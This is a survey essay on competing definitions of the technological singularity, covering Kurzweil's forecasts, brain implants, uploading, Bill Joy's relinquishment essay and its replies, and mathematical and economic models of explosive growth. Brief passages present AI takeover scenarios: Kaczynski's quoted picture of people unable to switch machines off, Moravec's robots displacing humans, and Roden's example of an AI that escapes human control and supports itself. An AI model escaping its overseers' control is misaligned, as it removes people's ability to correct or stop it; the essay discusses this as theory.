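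Modis is right that no exponential lasts for ever, and Kurzweil agrees. But to rule out the Singularity, Modis would have to show that the larger curve flattens too early for it, and the release dates of Windows can't show that. His forecast for the internet was also too low. He expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33%, but in 2024 Kurzweil wrote that smartphones and social media connected most of the world's population. Modis had allowed for a second wave of growth after a decade or so, but Kurzweil predicts successive waves, so this defence concedes a good deal to him. Computing has advanced more slowly than Kurzweil predicted, but Modis set its limit too low.

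Modis also thinks societies restrain trends that threaten to grow out of control. Annual American deaths in car accidents rose until the mid-1920s and then stayed near 24 per 100,000 people for over sixty years, although the number of cars kept growing. People might restrain human enhancement in a similar way, with laws or by refusing it. But in his example, society limited the deaths, not the number of cars. It might likewise control the side effects of brain implants while their use spread.

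### The merger with machines

In 2005, Kurzweil expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s and the Singularity to come in 2045. In the Turing test, judges exchange text messages with a machine and with people and try to tell which is which. In 2024, he still expected a machine to pass by 2029 and the Singularity to come around 2045.

Other parts of the forecast have changed. Later in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that "nanobots", robots the size of a blood cell or smaller, would be viable by the 2020s. The table compares these predictions with those in the sequel.

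| | 2005 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the Singularity | A period of very rapid change that transforms human life irreversibly | The event in which people merge with AI and greatly expand their intelligence |
| Nanotechnology | Nanobots viable by the 2020s | Nanotechnology maturing during the 2030s |
| Link with the brain | Billions of nanobots in the brain's capillaries | Virtual neurons in the cloud, connected to the brain in the 2030s |
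| Gain in intelligence | Trillions of trillions of times by 2100 | Millions of times by 2045 |

The 2024 definition is narrower than the 2005 one because it requires humans to merge with machines. Under the 2005 definition, a very fast and irreversible change to human life caused by technology would count as the Singularity even if nobody merged with a machine.

The merger of humans and machines has always depended on AI. In Kurzweil's 2005 version, machines first reach human-level intelligence and then improve their own designs faster than any unaided person can follow. Nanobots connect this machine intelligence to people's neurons. He argues that the biological part of a person's mind has a fixed capacity while the artificial part at least doubles in power each year, so the artificial part must eventually predominate.

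It would do so quickly. Suppose an implant starts out doing 1% as much thinking as the brain it is attached to, and doubles in power every year. After seven years it does more thinking than the brain. After twenty it does about 10,000 times as much, and the brain contributes less than 0.01% of the person's thinking.

The name "post-human singularity" only partly fits what Kurzweil describes, because something close to the AI-based singularity has to happen along the way and most of the resulting intelligence is artificial. The "post-" doesn't fit his view either, since he says that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". He sees people as the species that tries to go beyond its present limits, so a civilization that overcame all of them would be more human than ever, and it's hard to see what could count as posthuman.

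The plan also has a gap that was less visible in 2005. At that time he thought the most promising way to build human-level AI was to work out how the brain does it, and he expected a detailed understanding of all the brain's regions within two decades. Researchers have instead built capable AI by training large neural networks on data, and they still lack that understanding. This hardly matters for the AI-based singularity, but it matters a great deal for a merger, because engineers who want to add working parts to a brain need to know how the existing parts work.

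### What brain implants can do

A brain–computer interface records brain activity and translates it into commands for a machine, or sends signals from a machine to the brain. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that within the coming decade, simple interfaces would affect daily life much as smartphones do.

Brain implants produced impressive medical results in 2025. A team at the University of California, Davis, gave a synthetic voice to a man who could not speak clearly because of the disease ALS. The team used 256 electrodes in his brain to detect his attempts to speak, and a computer turned them into sound almost at once. He could change his intonation to ask a question, and could sing short melodies. Listeners understood nearly 60% of his words, compared with 4% without the device. Researchers at Stanford and their colleagues worked with four people with severe paralysis and decoded sentences that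 participants only imagined saying. In the best case they got about three-quarters of the words right. The company Neuralink said in September 2025 that twelve people had received its implant, which lets people with paralysis control a computer by thinking about movement.

All these devices carry an intended word or movement out of the brain. They don't make anyone think faster or remember more. Kurzweil's merger would also require signals to travel into the brain and artificial neurons to take part in thinking. Cochlear implants do send signals inwards, but they deliver sound to a nerve that evolved to carry it. No existing implant does anything comparable for reasoning.

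Kurzweil would warn against judging an exponential trend by its early stages. He tells of a man who goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1% of his lake, and comes home to find it full after seven doublings. The warning is fair when applied to the number of implant users. If Neuralink's twelve users doubled every year, there would be about 12,000 in 2035 and 12 million in 2045, and growth could be faster. But unlike the lily pads, which only had to multiply, the implants would have to become a different kind of device, and counting their users doesn't measure progress towards that.

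### Editing genes and copying brains

Two other proposals do not need AI to come first. One is a version of the biological route among Vinge's four, which the philosopher David Pearce calls the "biointelligence explosion". As Eden and colleagues summarize it, people would rewrite their own genetic code and so "bootstrap" themselves to superintelligence. This is Good's loop with people in place of machines, because more intelligent people could find better changes to make. Pearce expects the successors of present-day humans to keep a biological core. He also expects them to differ from us in ways that IQ tests mostly don't measure, by being more social and more intensely conscious, and he thinks they may end suffering throughout the living world.

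Gene editing would make human reproduction extendible in Chalmers's sense. But editing embryos would be a slow way to raise intelligence, because each round of improvement has to wait for children to grow up and become researchers. At 25 years a round, a programme that began in 2030 would finish its third round in 2105. Even with a steady gain of 10% per generation, intelligence would have risen by only a third. Editing the genes of adults would be quicker, but their brains have already grown. This process could still transform humanity over many centuries, though few people would call that an intelligence explosion.

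The other proposal is whole-brain emulation, also called uploading. Researchers would scan a person's brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. They would not need a general theory of intelligence, because they could copy an existing intelligence. Randal Koene calls the result a "substrate-independent mind", meaning a mind that can run on more than one kind of material. He argues that intelligence brings autonomy, so such minds may come to hold values that people find alien. He still hopes human values will play a large part in these minds, since they will have started as copies of human brains.

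How hard it is to emulate a brain depends on how much detail the copy needs. Kurzweil estimates that it takes 10^16 calculations per second to reproduce what the regions of the brain do, and 10^19 to also reproduce the finer processes inside neurons and their connections. If computing power doubles every sixteen months, it takes about thirteen years to grow a thousandfold. So if his estimates are roughly right, needing the finer detail would delay the necessary hardware but not put it out of reach.

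The scanning is harder. In 2005 Kurzweil reported that the highest-resolution methods destroyed the brain, and that one of them took a month to scan a mouse brain. He wanted to send nanobots through the capillaries of a living brain instead. But the cells lining those capillaries fit together so tightly that a robot would have to be less than about 20 nanometres wide to slip through, and he admitted that a robot that small could do little. He suggested that a larger robot, which nobody has built, could stay in the blood and reach through the lining with a very thin arm.

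The biologist Dennis Bray concludes from the brain's biochemistry that a working emulation may have to include much more than neurons and their connections. Kurzweil thinks the brain's underlying design must be fairly simple, because the human genome, once compressed, contains at most about 100 million bytes, less than the program for Microsoft Word. But a small genome doesn't necessarily make a brain simple to simulate. A bread recipe can fit on a card because the baker doesn't need to know the complicated chemistry of a rising loaf. Kurzweil replies that the cell's machinery adds little information to the genome, but someone simulating a brain would still have to calculate the chemistry that happens by itself in a real one.

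Brain emulation is also hard to classify as one kind of singularity. Chalmers treats it as a way to create AI, while Koene treats it as a way for human minds to continue in another form. If an emulated engineer ran a thousand times faster than the original and designed faster computers to run on, people could reasonably call the result either AI-based or post-human.

### When is a being posthuman?

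Defining posthumans as human descendants with far greater abilities doesn't specify how much greater those abilities must be, or whether a machine can be a descendant. The philosopher David Roden gives a more precise account in his "disconnection thesis". He defines humanity broadly as a system that includes biological humans and the technologies, institutions and domestic animals that depend on them. A being becomes posthuman when technological change enables it to leave this system and pursue its own goals. Its descendants outside the system are also posthuman.

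Under Roden's test, a woman whose implants make her a thousand times more intelligent is not posthuman if she still has a job and a place in human society. An AI that escaped human control and could support itself would be posthuman, even though it was never a person, because people made it and it then left human society. The AI-based singularity could therefore produce posthumans, while Kurzweil's merger might produce none, since he expects people and machines to remain one civilization.

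The test requires independence but doesn't specify what the independent being would be like. Roden thinks such beings may have features that nobody could predict from the history that produced them, and he worries that humanity's moral heritage could disappear entirely. Kurzweil expects the intelligence that emerges from the Singularity to have great respect for its biological origins, but if Roden is right, nobody can guarantee that.

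## Did Bill Joy describe a singularity?

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, heard Kurzweil's forecast in a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, after both men had spoken at the same conference. Kurzweil was telling the philosopher John Searle that people would become robots or fuse with them. Joy had always regarded such robots as science fiction, and it unsettled him to hear someone he respected argue that they might arrive soon.

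Joy (2000) argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* that people should give up some kinds of research before the results destroyed them. *Wired* published the essay that April, and Joy's name has often been linked to the general sense of "singularity" since. But the words "singularity" and "irreversible" do not occur in the essay or its fifteen notes. Joy doesn't mention Vinge or Good, and von Neumann's name appears only in "von Neumann probes", hypothetical spacecraft that copy themselves as they travel from star to star.

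### The argument for relinquishment

Kurzweil gave Joy part of his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* before it was published. The passage that troubled Joy most describes two futures in which machines do everything better than people. In one, people let machines make more and more of their decisions, because the machines decide better. Eventually society becomes too complex for people to run, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the other, a small elite controls the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work. It may then kill everyone else, persuade them to have fewer children until they die out, or keep them like domestic animals.

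Readers of Kurzweil's book had to turn the page to learn that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written the passage. His bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage's reasoning.

Joy found support for it in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. When a land bridge joined North and South America, northern mammals displaced almost all of the south's marsupials within a few thousand years. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would do the same to people by driving up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could not afford to live. Governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output, but he expected robots to succeed us eventually.

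Kaczynski and Moravec were writing about machines that outdo people, but Joy's own argument also covers things with no intelligence. He groups genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together as "GNR" because their products may be able to copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but if a replicator and all its copies each make a new copy every hour, there are about 17 million after a day and 280 trillion after two. Computer viruses also copy themselves, but Joy thought that at worst they disable machines and networks, whereas GNR replicators could do damage in the physical world.

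Nuclear weapons required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes usually required large facilities. Joy expected GNR technologies to require none of these. He wrote that "knowledge alone will enable the use of them", which would let individuals or small groups cause harm on a scale once possible only for states.

This is too strong, since someone who knows how to make a virus still needs equipment, materials and practice. But Joy only needs the weaker claim that a small group could get these things without anyone noticing.

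Joy described a different disaster for each of the three technologies. For genetics, he recalled Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist avenges his murdered family by releasing a disease that kills selectively. For nanotechnology, he feared "gray goo", tiny replicators that spread through the biosphere and destroy it. For robotics, he thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and that a robot species would then be only a small step away.

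Joy considers two ways of living with these dangers and rejects both. Some people could leave Earth, but most would have to stay behind, and the emigrants might take the danger with them. Engineers could build defences, such as a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, but such a system might malfunction and attack the biosphere. He thinks the only realistic option is relinquishment, which means not developing the most dangerous technologies, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

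Joy's main precedent is the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, which international treaties on biological and chemical weapons later reinforced. He proposes a similar system of inspection on a much larger scale, and an ethical code for scientists modelled on the Hippocratic oath.

The precedent of biological weapons only partly supports Joy's proposal. Governments gave up the weapons, but biologists kept studying the same germs. Joy wants people to give up some of the knowledge too, in fields where companies expect to make a lot of money. He admits that commercial and military uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics are hard to separate, and that people who value their privacy would resist inspections.

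### The replies

Kurzweil (2000) replied that October in *Promise and Peril* and agreed with much of the essay. He wrote that he had helped to bring these dangers to Joy's attention and often defended Joy against people who thought them impossible. He objected to giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology, because many separate projects were making things smaller and there was no single programme to cancel. He argued that a ban would also deny treatments to the sick and drive the research underground, where terrorists might gain a monopoly on it.

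Joy and Kurzweil both quoted Kaczynski, who had argued that people cannot keep only the good parts of technology and so should give up all of it. Kurzweil agreed that the good and bad parts were entangled, but he concluded that people should give up only narrow, carefully chosen activities.

He called this "fine-grained" relinquishment. Nanotechnologists would agree not to build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. They could also make each replicator fetch its instructions from a secure central server, a design that the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle called the "Broadcast Architecture".

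These rules would help prevent accidents among people who follow them, but Joy's worst case includes someone who wants to cause a catastrophe. Kurzweil proposes oversight, surveillance and technical defences against such people. He also admits that the server design is impossible in biology, where he expects the danger to come first.

He takes some comfort from computer viruses, whose harm he puts at less than a thousandth of the benefit that people get from computers and networks. If such replicators could kill people, he adds, the response would be much more vigorous. The comparison is weak, because an owner can wipe an infected computer and restore its files. A record of small, repairable losses also provides little evidence about a disaster that could happen only once.

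Joy seems to have settled on a moderate position. According to Kurzweil, the two men had agreed in public and private discussions that technology "will and should progress" and differed mainly over how much to relinquish. Kurzweil's account fits Joy's essay, in which Joy wrote of relinquishing "certain GNR technologies" and thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing. Joy never listed the research he wanted to stop, so it is hard to say how far apart they were.

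John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who write about technology and society, disputed Joy's claim that people were entering the century with "no plan, no control, no brakes". In *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they accused him of tunnel vision because he followed the likely path of each technology and overlooked the laws, markets and organizations around it. They recalled a physicist who predicted in 1940 that uranium would soon heat homes and power family rockets.

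Their best example of a brake is genetically modified food, which seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s until protesters, regulators and consumers turned against it. One company earned less than a million dollars from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn turned up in other crops. But consumers have this power only over companies that want to sell them something, so they can't use it to stop someone who wants to start an epidemic.

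Brown and Duguid also argue that anything that replicates needs a suitable environment, which people can change, as they did by introducing sanitation and making spitting in public unacceptable. The economist Thomas Malthus mistakenly ignored such changes. By his reasoning, the human population should have grown 256-fold by 2000, but it grew about sixfold.

This is a good answer to gray goo, since a tiny machine would have to find energy and materials outside the laboratory that built it, but it is weaker against an engineered germ, whose natural environment is the human body. Brown and Duguid reply that a virus mustn't be too deadly, or it destroys the hosts it needs. That limits how long a virus can last, but a murderer might not care if the virus died out after killing his victims.

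Their reassurance about robots is now the least convincing part of their argument. They thought robots were a long way from common sense because robots could not learn in any significant way. They also cited a conference in 2000 where experts collectively rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale from zero to five. Machines have since learned to hold conversations and write software, though that doesn't show that they will displace anyone.

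Joy's forecasts have a mixed record. He thought molecular "assemblers", machines that build things atom by atom, would probably become feasible within twenty years, but they have not. He also expected the computers of 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That requires a doubling every eighteen months, which is slightly slower than the rate Kurzweil reported in 2024 for computing power per dollar.

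The absence of a GNR catastrophe so far doesn't show that Joy was wrong to worry. Brown and Duguid point out that a warning can make its own prediction false if people act on it, and they hoped Joy's would.

### Whose definition is it?

Neither Kurzweil nor Brown and Duguid used the word "singularity" in their replies, although Vinge had made it familiar to science fiction readers years before. The 2012 overview chapter by Eden and colleagues connects the word to Joy's essay most clearly.

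They begin by saying Joy claimed that new technologies "are threatening to make humans an endangered species". In the next sentence, which starts with "Indeed", they say that a growing number of scientists, philosophers and forecasters expect a technological singularity. They define it as "an event or phase that will radically change human civilization", and perhaps human nature, before the middle of the century. They cite Paul and Cox, Broderick, Garreau and Kurzweil for this, but not Joy.

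The chapter's abstract, in the University of Essex's online record, repeats the same two sentences without the citations. Anyone who reads only the abstract sees Joy's name, then "Indeed", then a definition with no other name beside it, which may be how some readers came to think the definition was Joy's. The phrase about an endangered species may not be Joy's either, because it comes from the line under his essay's title, which editors write at most magazines.

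The word "irreversible" in discussions of Joy comes from Brown and Duguid rather than Joy. They wrote that he saw a "possibly irreversible challenge to society's continued existence", which is a fair summary of his fears.

The general sense is therefore not Joy's definition. The idea goes back at least to Ulam's report of von Neumann's remark, and the best-known wording, in which technology "irreversibly" transforms human life, comes from Kurzweil in 2005. Eden and colleagues used the phrase "event or phase" to summarize other writers.

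Joy might still have described a singularity without using the word. He comes closest when he writes that the new technologies give people the opportunity "to completely redesign the world, for better or worse". Such a redesign would be a radical change to civilization. But the essay is mainly about disasters that he thinks people can still prevent, and the redesigned world is only background to them.

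Joy also discusses the narrower kinds of singularity. He imagines an intelligent robot that makes "evolved copies of itself", but he doesn't say that each copy would be more intelligent than the last, as Good's intelligence explosion requires. He is a critic of the post-human singularity, since he doubts that people who download their minds into machines, as Kurzweil hopes they will, would still be human in any sense we understand.

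An engineered plague is also close to what Vinge contrasted with a singularity. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a guide to the word's competing uses, includes a longer extract from Vinge's 1983 article. In it, Vinge wrote that nuclear war or "biological pestilence" might explain why the universe seems empty of other intelligent life. He then said that nothing makes a species' future as unknowable as technical progress. Joy feared disasters he could imagine, such as gray goo and the White Plague, rather than the unimaginable future that worried Vinge.

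Joy's account better fits a much older idea, the "singular points" that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described in an 1873 essay, which Transpolitica also quotes. At a singular point, a cause too small to notice has enormous effects. Maxwell's examples include a rock balanced on a mountainside and "the little spore which blights all the potatoes". Both a laboratory accident that releases a single replicator and a spark that starts a forest fire would be singular points, so Maxwell's idea is much broader than a technological singularity.

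### What exactly cannot be undone?

Joy believed some changes are permanent, even if he never called them irreversible. At least four kinds of permanence come up in the debate about his essay, and his argument doesn't depend on all of them.

Joy warns of human extinction, which would be permanent. He cites the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a "better than even chance" of surviving. Joy argues that a clear danger of extinction would justify limits on the search for knowledge.

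But Joy could make nearly the same argument about a disaster that humanity survived. The world's population doubled from four to eight billion in about fifty years, so if a plague killed half of all people, the population might recover within a lifetime. The deaths would still be a very strong reason not to create the plague. Joy notes that estimates of extinction risk leave out many horrid outcomes that fall short of extinction. His argument requires enormous harm, whether or not humanity could recover from it.

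Joy's argument depends more on the claim that people cannot withdraw knowledge once it has spread. Uranium has to be mined and refined, he says, but ideas can be copied freely: "Once they are out, they are out." He wants to stop some research in advance because people cannot try out a discovery and then unlearn it if it proves dangerous.

Permanent knowledge does not make harm inevitable, though. People still know how to make chemical weapons, which is why treaties with inspections exist. Permanent knowledge is also too common to be enough for a singularity on its own. For example, nobody could make the world forget that washing hands prevents infection.

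Kaczynski's passage describes a different danger, dependence on machines. People could physically switch the machines off, but they would die if they did. Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that the merger with machines would come gradually and that people would get used to it. Gradual change may be less of a shock, but it doesn't rule out dependence, which usually grows through small steps that each seem sensible. For example, a family might move to a suburb without buses and later find that it cannot manage without a car.

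The case for relinquishment doesn't require dependence on machines, because an engineered plague would be just as deadly to people who had never relied on them. But dependence is the closest of the four to what Kurzweil meant in 2005 by an irreversible transformation of human life, because people survive it and live differently afterwards.

Institutions can also make a change hard to reverse, when companies or governments keep going because they would lose too much by stopping alone. Joy's example is the atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb had driven the project, but the physicists continued after Germany surrendered, and Joy thinks this was probably because of momentum. Kurzweil describes the same pressure when he says that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for companies and nations.

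Joy's argument depends on this pressure being strong enough to make relinquishment urgent, but not so strong that institutions can't stop. He believes there is still time, but that "the last chance to assert control—the fail-safe point—is rapidly approaching". This is the nearest he comes to describing a point of no return. He doesn't explain how anyone would recognize it, which is a serious gap in an argument about urgency.

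### "Uncontrollable and irreversible"

Some current definitions of the singularity use both these words. In *What is the technological singularity?*, on IBM's website, Mucci (2024) describes a theoretical scenario in which technological growth "becomes uncontrollable and irreversible" and changes civilization in profound and unpredictable ways.

Mucci describes the growth of technology as irreversible, whereas Kurzweil's 2005 definition applies the word to the change in human life. Joy's worst disasters would not fit Mucci's definition, because technological growth would end if gray goo or a plague wiped out humanity. Yet Mucci includes "grey goo" in his list of possible outcomes of the singularity.

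In his next sentence, Mucci says that in theory AI drives the process, by surpassing people and improving itself. He is describing the AI-based singularity if this is part of the definition, but if it is only a theory about the cause, some other technology could bring about a singularity too. He later writes that technological evolution is "generally irreversible". If so, irreversibility doesn't distinguish a singularity from ordinary progress.

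These definitions are broad enough to include the adoption of farming, which transformed human life. The change was irreversible, because most of today's eight billion people would starve if they went back to hunting and gathering. It was uncontrolled, because nobody decided on humanity's behalf to take up farming. It was also unpredictable, because the first farmers could not have foreseen cities, writing or taxes.

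The industrial revolution passes the same test, and Joy says it has improved everyone's life "immeasurably". Eden and colleagues report that the futurists Alvin and Heidi Toffler, in their 1970 book *Future Shock*, considered the later move to a society based on knowledge even more important than it, and called that move the "second great divide in human history".

According to Transpolitica, the organization Singularity University uses "singularity" even more loosely, for the disruption when any new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film. By that definition there would be a great many singularities, most of which people would hardly remember.

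Transpolitica prefers a strict definition of the singularity as an unprecedented break in human history that is set off by AI comprehensively more intelligent than people, takes at most about a decade and has practically unforeseeable results. The table applies four definitions to farming, the industrial revolution and the kind of plague that Joy feared.

| Definition | Farming | Industrial revolution | Engineered plague |
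|---|---|---|---|
| Mucci, first sentence only | Fits, if "uncontrollable" means that nobody was in charge | Fits in the same way | Does not fit if it ends technological growth |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Too slow | Debatable | Debatable, since the harm need not come from a rapid pace of change |
| Eden and colleagues, "event or phase" | Only the date excludes it | Only the date excludes it | Fits if it happens before 2050 and changes civilization |
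| Transpolitica | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |

Speed is the most natural way to exclude farming, which took thousands of years to spread. Kurzweil requires very rapid change in his definition but doesn't say how rapid. If the change has to happen within one lifetime, the industrial revolution may still count. Someone born in Manchester in 1770 who lived to be eighty would have seen a market town turn into an industrial city with railways. If the change has to happen within ten years, the industrial revolution doesn't count, but neither does the merger of humans and machines that Kurzweil describes if it takes several decades.

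Requiring a superintelligence would exclude farming and the industrial revolution, but then the general sense would no longer be general. Its defenders could instead accept that farming was a singularity. That is consistent, but humanity would then have already been through at least one, and calling the next great change a singularity would give no reason to expect it to be stranger or more dangerous than the last.

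## Does a technological singularity need a quantity that goes to infinity?

One way to distinguish a singularity from farming or the industrial revolution is to define it mathematically. In a finite-time singularity, some quantity, such as population, economic output or machine intelligence, follows a formula that reaches infinity at a definite date. The formula gives a date, which looser definitions cannot do, but nothing real reaches infinity.

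### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity x grows exponentially when it increases by a constant percentage per unit of time. The formula is dx/dt = rx, where dx/dt is the rate at which x increases. In hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = kx², so the percentage growth rate is proportional to x and doubles when x doubles.

If x starts at 1, the first formula gives x = e^(rt) after t years and the second gives x = 1/(1 − kt). The table uses 0.05 a year for both r and k, so both quantities start out growing at 5% a year.

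| Years | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 19 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.7 | No finite value |

A quantity that grows exponentially eventually passes any level, but it is finite at every date. The hyperbola takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into twenty years. Chalmers's speed explosion likewise fits any number of doublings into four years.

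Most of the hyperbola's rise comes at the very end. One day before the twenty years are up, x is only about 7,300. A real process could therefore follow the formula until the last day and grow less than ten-thousandfold.

Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example dA/dt = A log(A), where A is the ability of an AI system. A is finite at every date, but if it starts at 2 and t is in years, it reaches about 168 after two years, 1.1 million after three and 27 quadrillion after four.

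Ord argues that the deciding factor is the "generation time", the time taken by each round in which an AI system helps to build a better one. If each round takes at least a month, at most 240 rounds fit into twenty years, and A stays finite however much each round adds. If the rounds shorten towards zero quickly enough, even a fixed gain per round will take A to infinity. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, get a similar result from different equations. In their model, any fixed delay, however short, between making an improvement and using it prevents the infinity. Growth is then roughly doubly exponential, as in Ord's example.

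Preventing a literal infinity is therefore easy, but it may make little practical difference, because few people would be reassured that growth to 27 quadrillion in four years is finite.

### Two curves that gave dates

The historian Henry Adams looked for a formula to describe the acceleration he had earlier measured in coal. His essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, dated 1 January 1909 and included in his book *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, divides history into phases of thought. Adams supposed that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before. A religious phase of 90,000 years led to a mechanical phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An electric phase would last about seventeen and a half years and an "ethereal" phase about four, which would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted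 until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025.

Adams's rule has a basic flaw, because its result depends on the unit of time. The square root of 300 years is about 17 years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, or five years. The series also has no natural end, and Adams stopped after the fourth phase. Repeated square roots approach one, so every later phase would last at least a year.

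Adams offered the formula tentatively. He left physicists to work out the real one, and to try another if theirs disagreed with the facts. He also thought a long stationary period might follow the limit.

The best-known finite-time singularity is about population. In 1960 three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois published a date for it in *Science*. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, accepted that crowding usually slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food. But people can communicate and cooperate against nature, so the authors supposed that a larger human population might grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got, for the year t:

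N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the hyperbolic growth described above, with each doubling taking about half the remaining time. The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. It reaches infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" made its forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. The paper jokes that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death". It also runs the formula backwards and finds a population of one 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

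In October 2026, Li and colleagues noted that the date was a month away and the population was still finite. The table compares the formula's values with approximate actual populations, in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| October 2026 | 1,700 | 8.3 |

The world's population stayed ahead of the forecast for more than thirty years. Stuart Umpleby reported that it was ahead in *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*, published in *Science* in 1987, and it was still ahead in 1994, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. But Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, dates the end of the hyperbolic trend to about 1970. Both can be right, because the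 population was already above the formula's prediction when its percentage growth rate stopped rising around 1970, and it didn't fall below the prediction until about 25 years later, in the mid-1990s.

*End of the world in 2026?*, a web article with an interactive version of the model, blames the failure on the lack of any limit on resources. That is a fair criticism of the formula, but growth actually slowed because people had fewer children, and birth rates were lowest in rich countries with plenty of food. Von Foerster and colleagues had assumed that better living conditions would keep raising the growth rate. Better conditions did raise it for a long time, because fewer children died, but people with better prospects then chose smaller families.

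The formula would have failed anyway, because people can't reproduce fast enough. From late 2022 it requires the population to grow by more than 25% a year. Women of childbearing age are about a quarter of the population, so each would need to have a baby every year, and even that would soon be too few. The paper suggested holding the population steady with a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would reduce families to slightly over two children on average. The world average is now close to that, mostly without any such mechanism.

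### When would an economy explode?

Economists have asked whether output could behave as the population formula did. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), distinguish two kinds of explosion. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a definite date. They think Kurzweil expects the first kind and Vinge the second, but they are probably wrong about Vinge, who said in 2005 that nothing need become infinite.

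For most of history, a larger population produced more ideas, which increased the food supply, which let the population grow further. That loop weakened once richer people stopped having larger families. As a result, world output has fallen far behind its long-run accelerating trend over the last half-century, according to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*. Automation could restore the loop, because an economy can use its output to build more machines.

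Aghion and colleagues work through several versions. If machines do all the work of making goods while technology improves steadily, the growth rate keeps rising but output never becomes infinite. If machines also do all the research, output can become infinite in finite time, provided that past discoveries make new ones easier on balance. Automating only part of the work can also be enough, but only if machines substitute well for people in the rest. (The published proof of this last result contains an error. Jones has marked it on his own copy, and credits Phil Trammell with a correct proof.)

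Their main objection is that growth is limited by what is essential but hard to improve. Computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly, and economic growth has not sped up. Even if a superintelligence made thinking free, the economy would still need energy and materials. Output would explode only if the superintelligence could also improve physical production without limit.

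Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, reduces the question to how well information can replace other inputs to production. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. It is above one if firms spend a larger share of their budgets on computing when computing gets cheaper, and below one if they spend a smaller share. If it is below one, better computers eventually stop adding to growth because production still depends on other inputs. A bakery with free computing, for example, still has to pay for flour. If it is above one, information becomes the dominant input and growth accelerates. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that makes capital 10% more productive each year, growth becomes extremely fast after about seventy years.

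Nordhaus then applied six tests, mainly to American data up to about 2015:

- The elasticity between capital and labour was too close to one to settle the matter.
- Productivity growth had peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014.
- The amount of capital per unit of output was not rising.
- He found no sign that mismeasurement was hiding an acceleration in industries outside information technology.
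- Capital's share of income was rising.
- Information technology's share of the capital stock was rising too.

By extending the last two trends, he estimated that a singularity was most of a century away at least.

These tests are good evidence that no economic singularity was under way in 2015. They are weaker evidence about when one might start, because extending a steady trend assumes that the acceleration in Nordhaus's model won't happen. He called this kind of projection "primitive". The data also predate the AI systems that now write software.

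For these tests, Nordhaus defines the singularity as growth above 20% a year. At that rate output doubles in slightly under four years, which would be extraordinary but finite. An economy could meet his definition with ordinary exponential growth.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) describes a larger break in which growth is still exponential. He divides two million years of world output into hunting, farming and industry, each of which grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. He thinks this weakly suggests that a new mode could appear within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. If industrial output doubles every fifteen years, an economy growing a hundred times faster doubles about every eight weeks and grows a hundredfold in a year. Three modes are very few to extrapolate from, but the example shows that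 a drastic break does not require a quantity that goes to infinity.

### Infinity in models of AI research

Kendiukhov separates a "weak" singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a "strong" one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. He prefers to model the strong one because people disagree about how to compare a machine with a person, whereas a quantity that becomes infinite passes any level they might choose. He adds that if the strong singularity happens, every other singularity has happened too, but this holds only for definitions based on the same quantity. His measure is processor performance, and infinitely fast processors would not by themselves produce a singularity defined as humans merging with machines.

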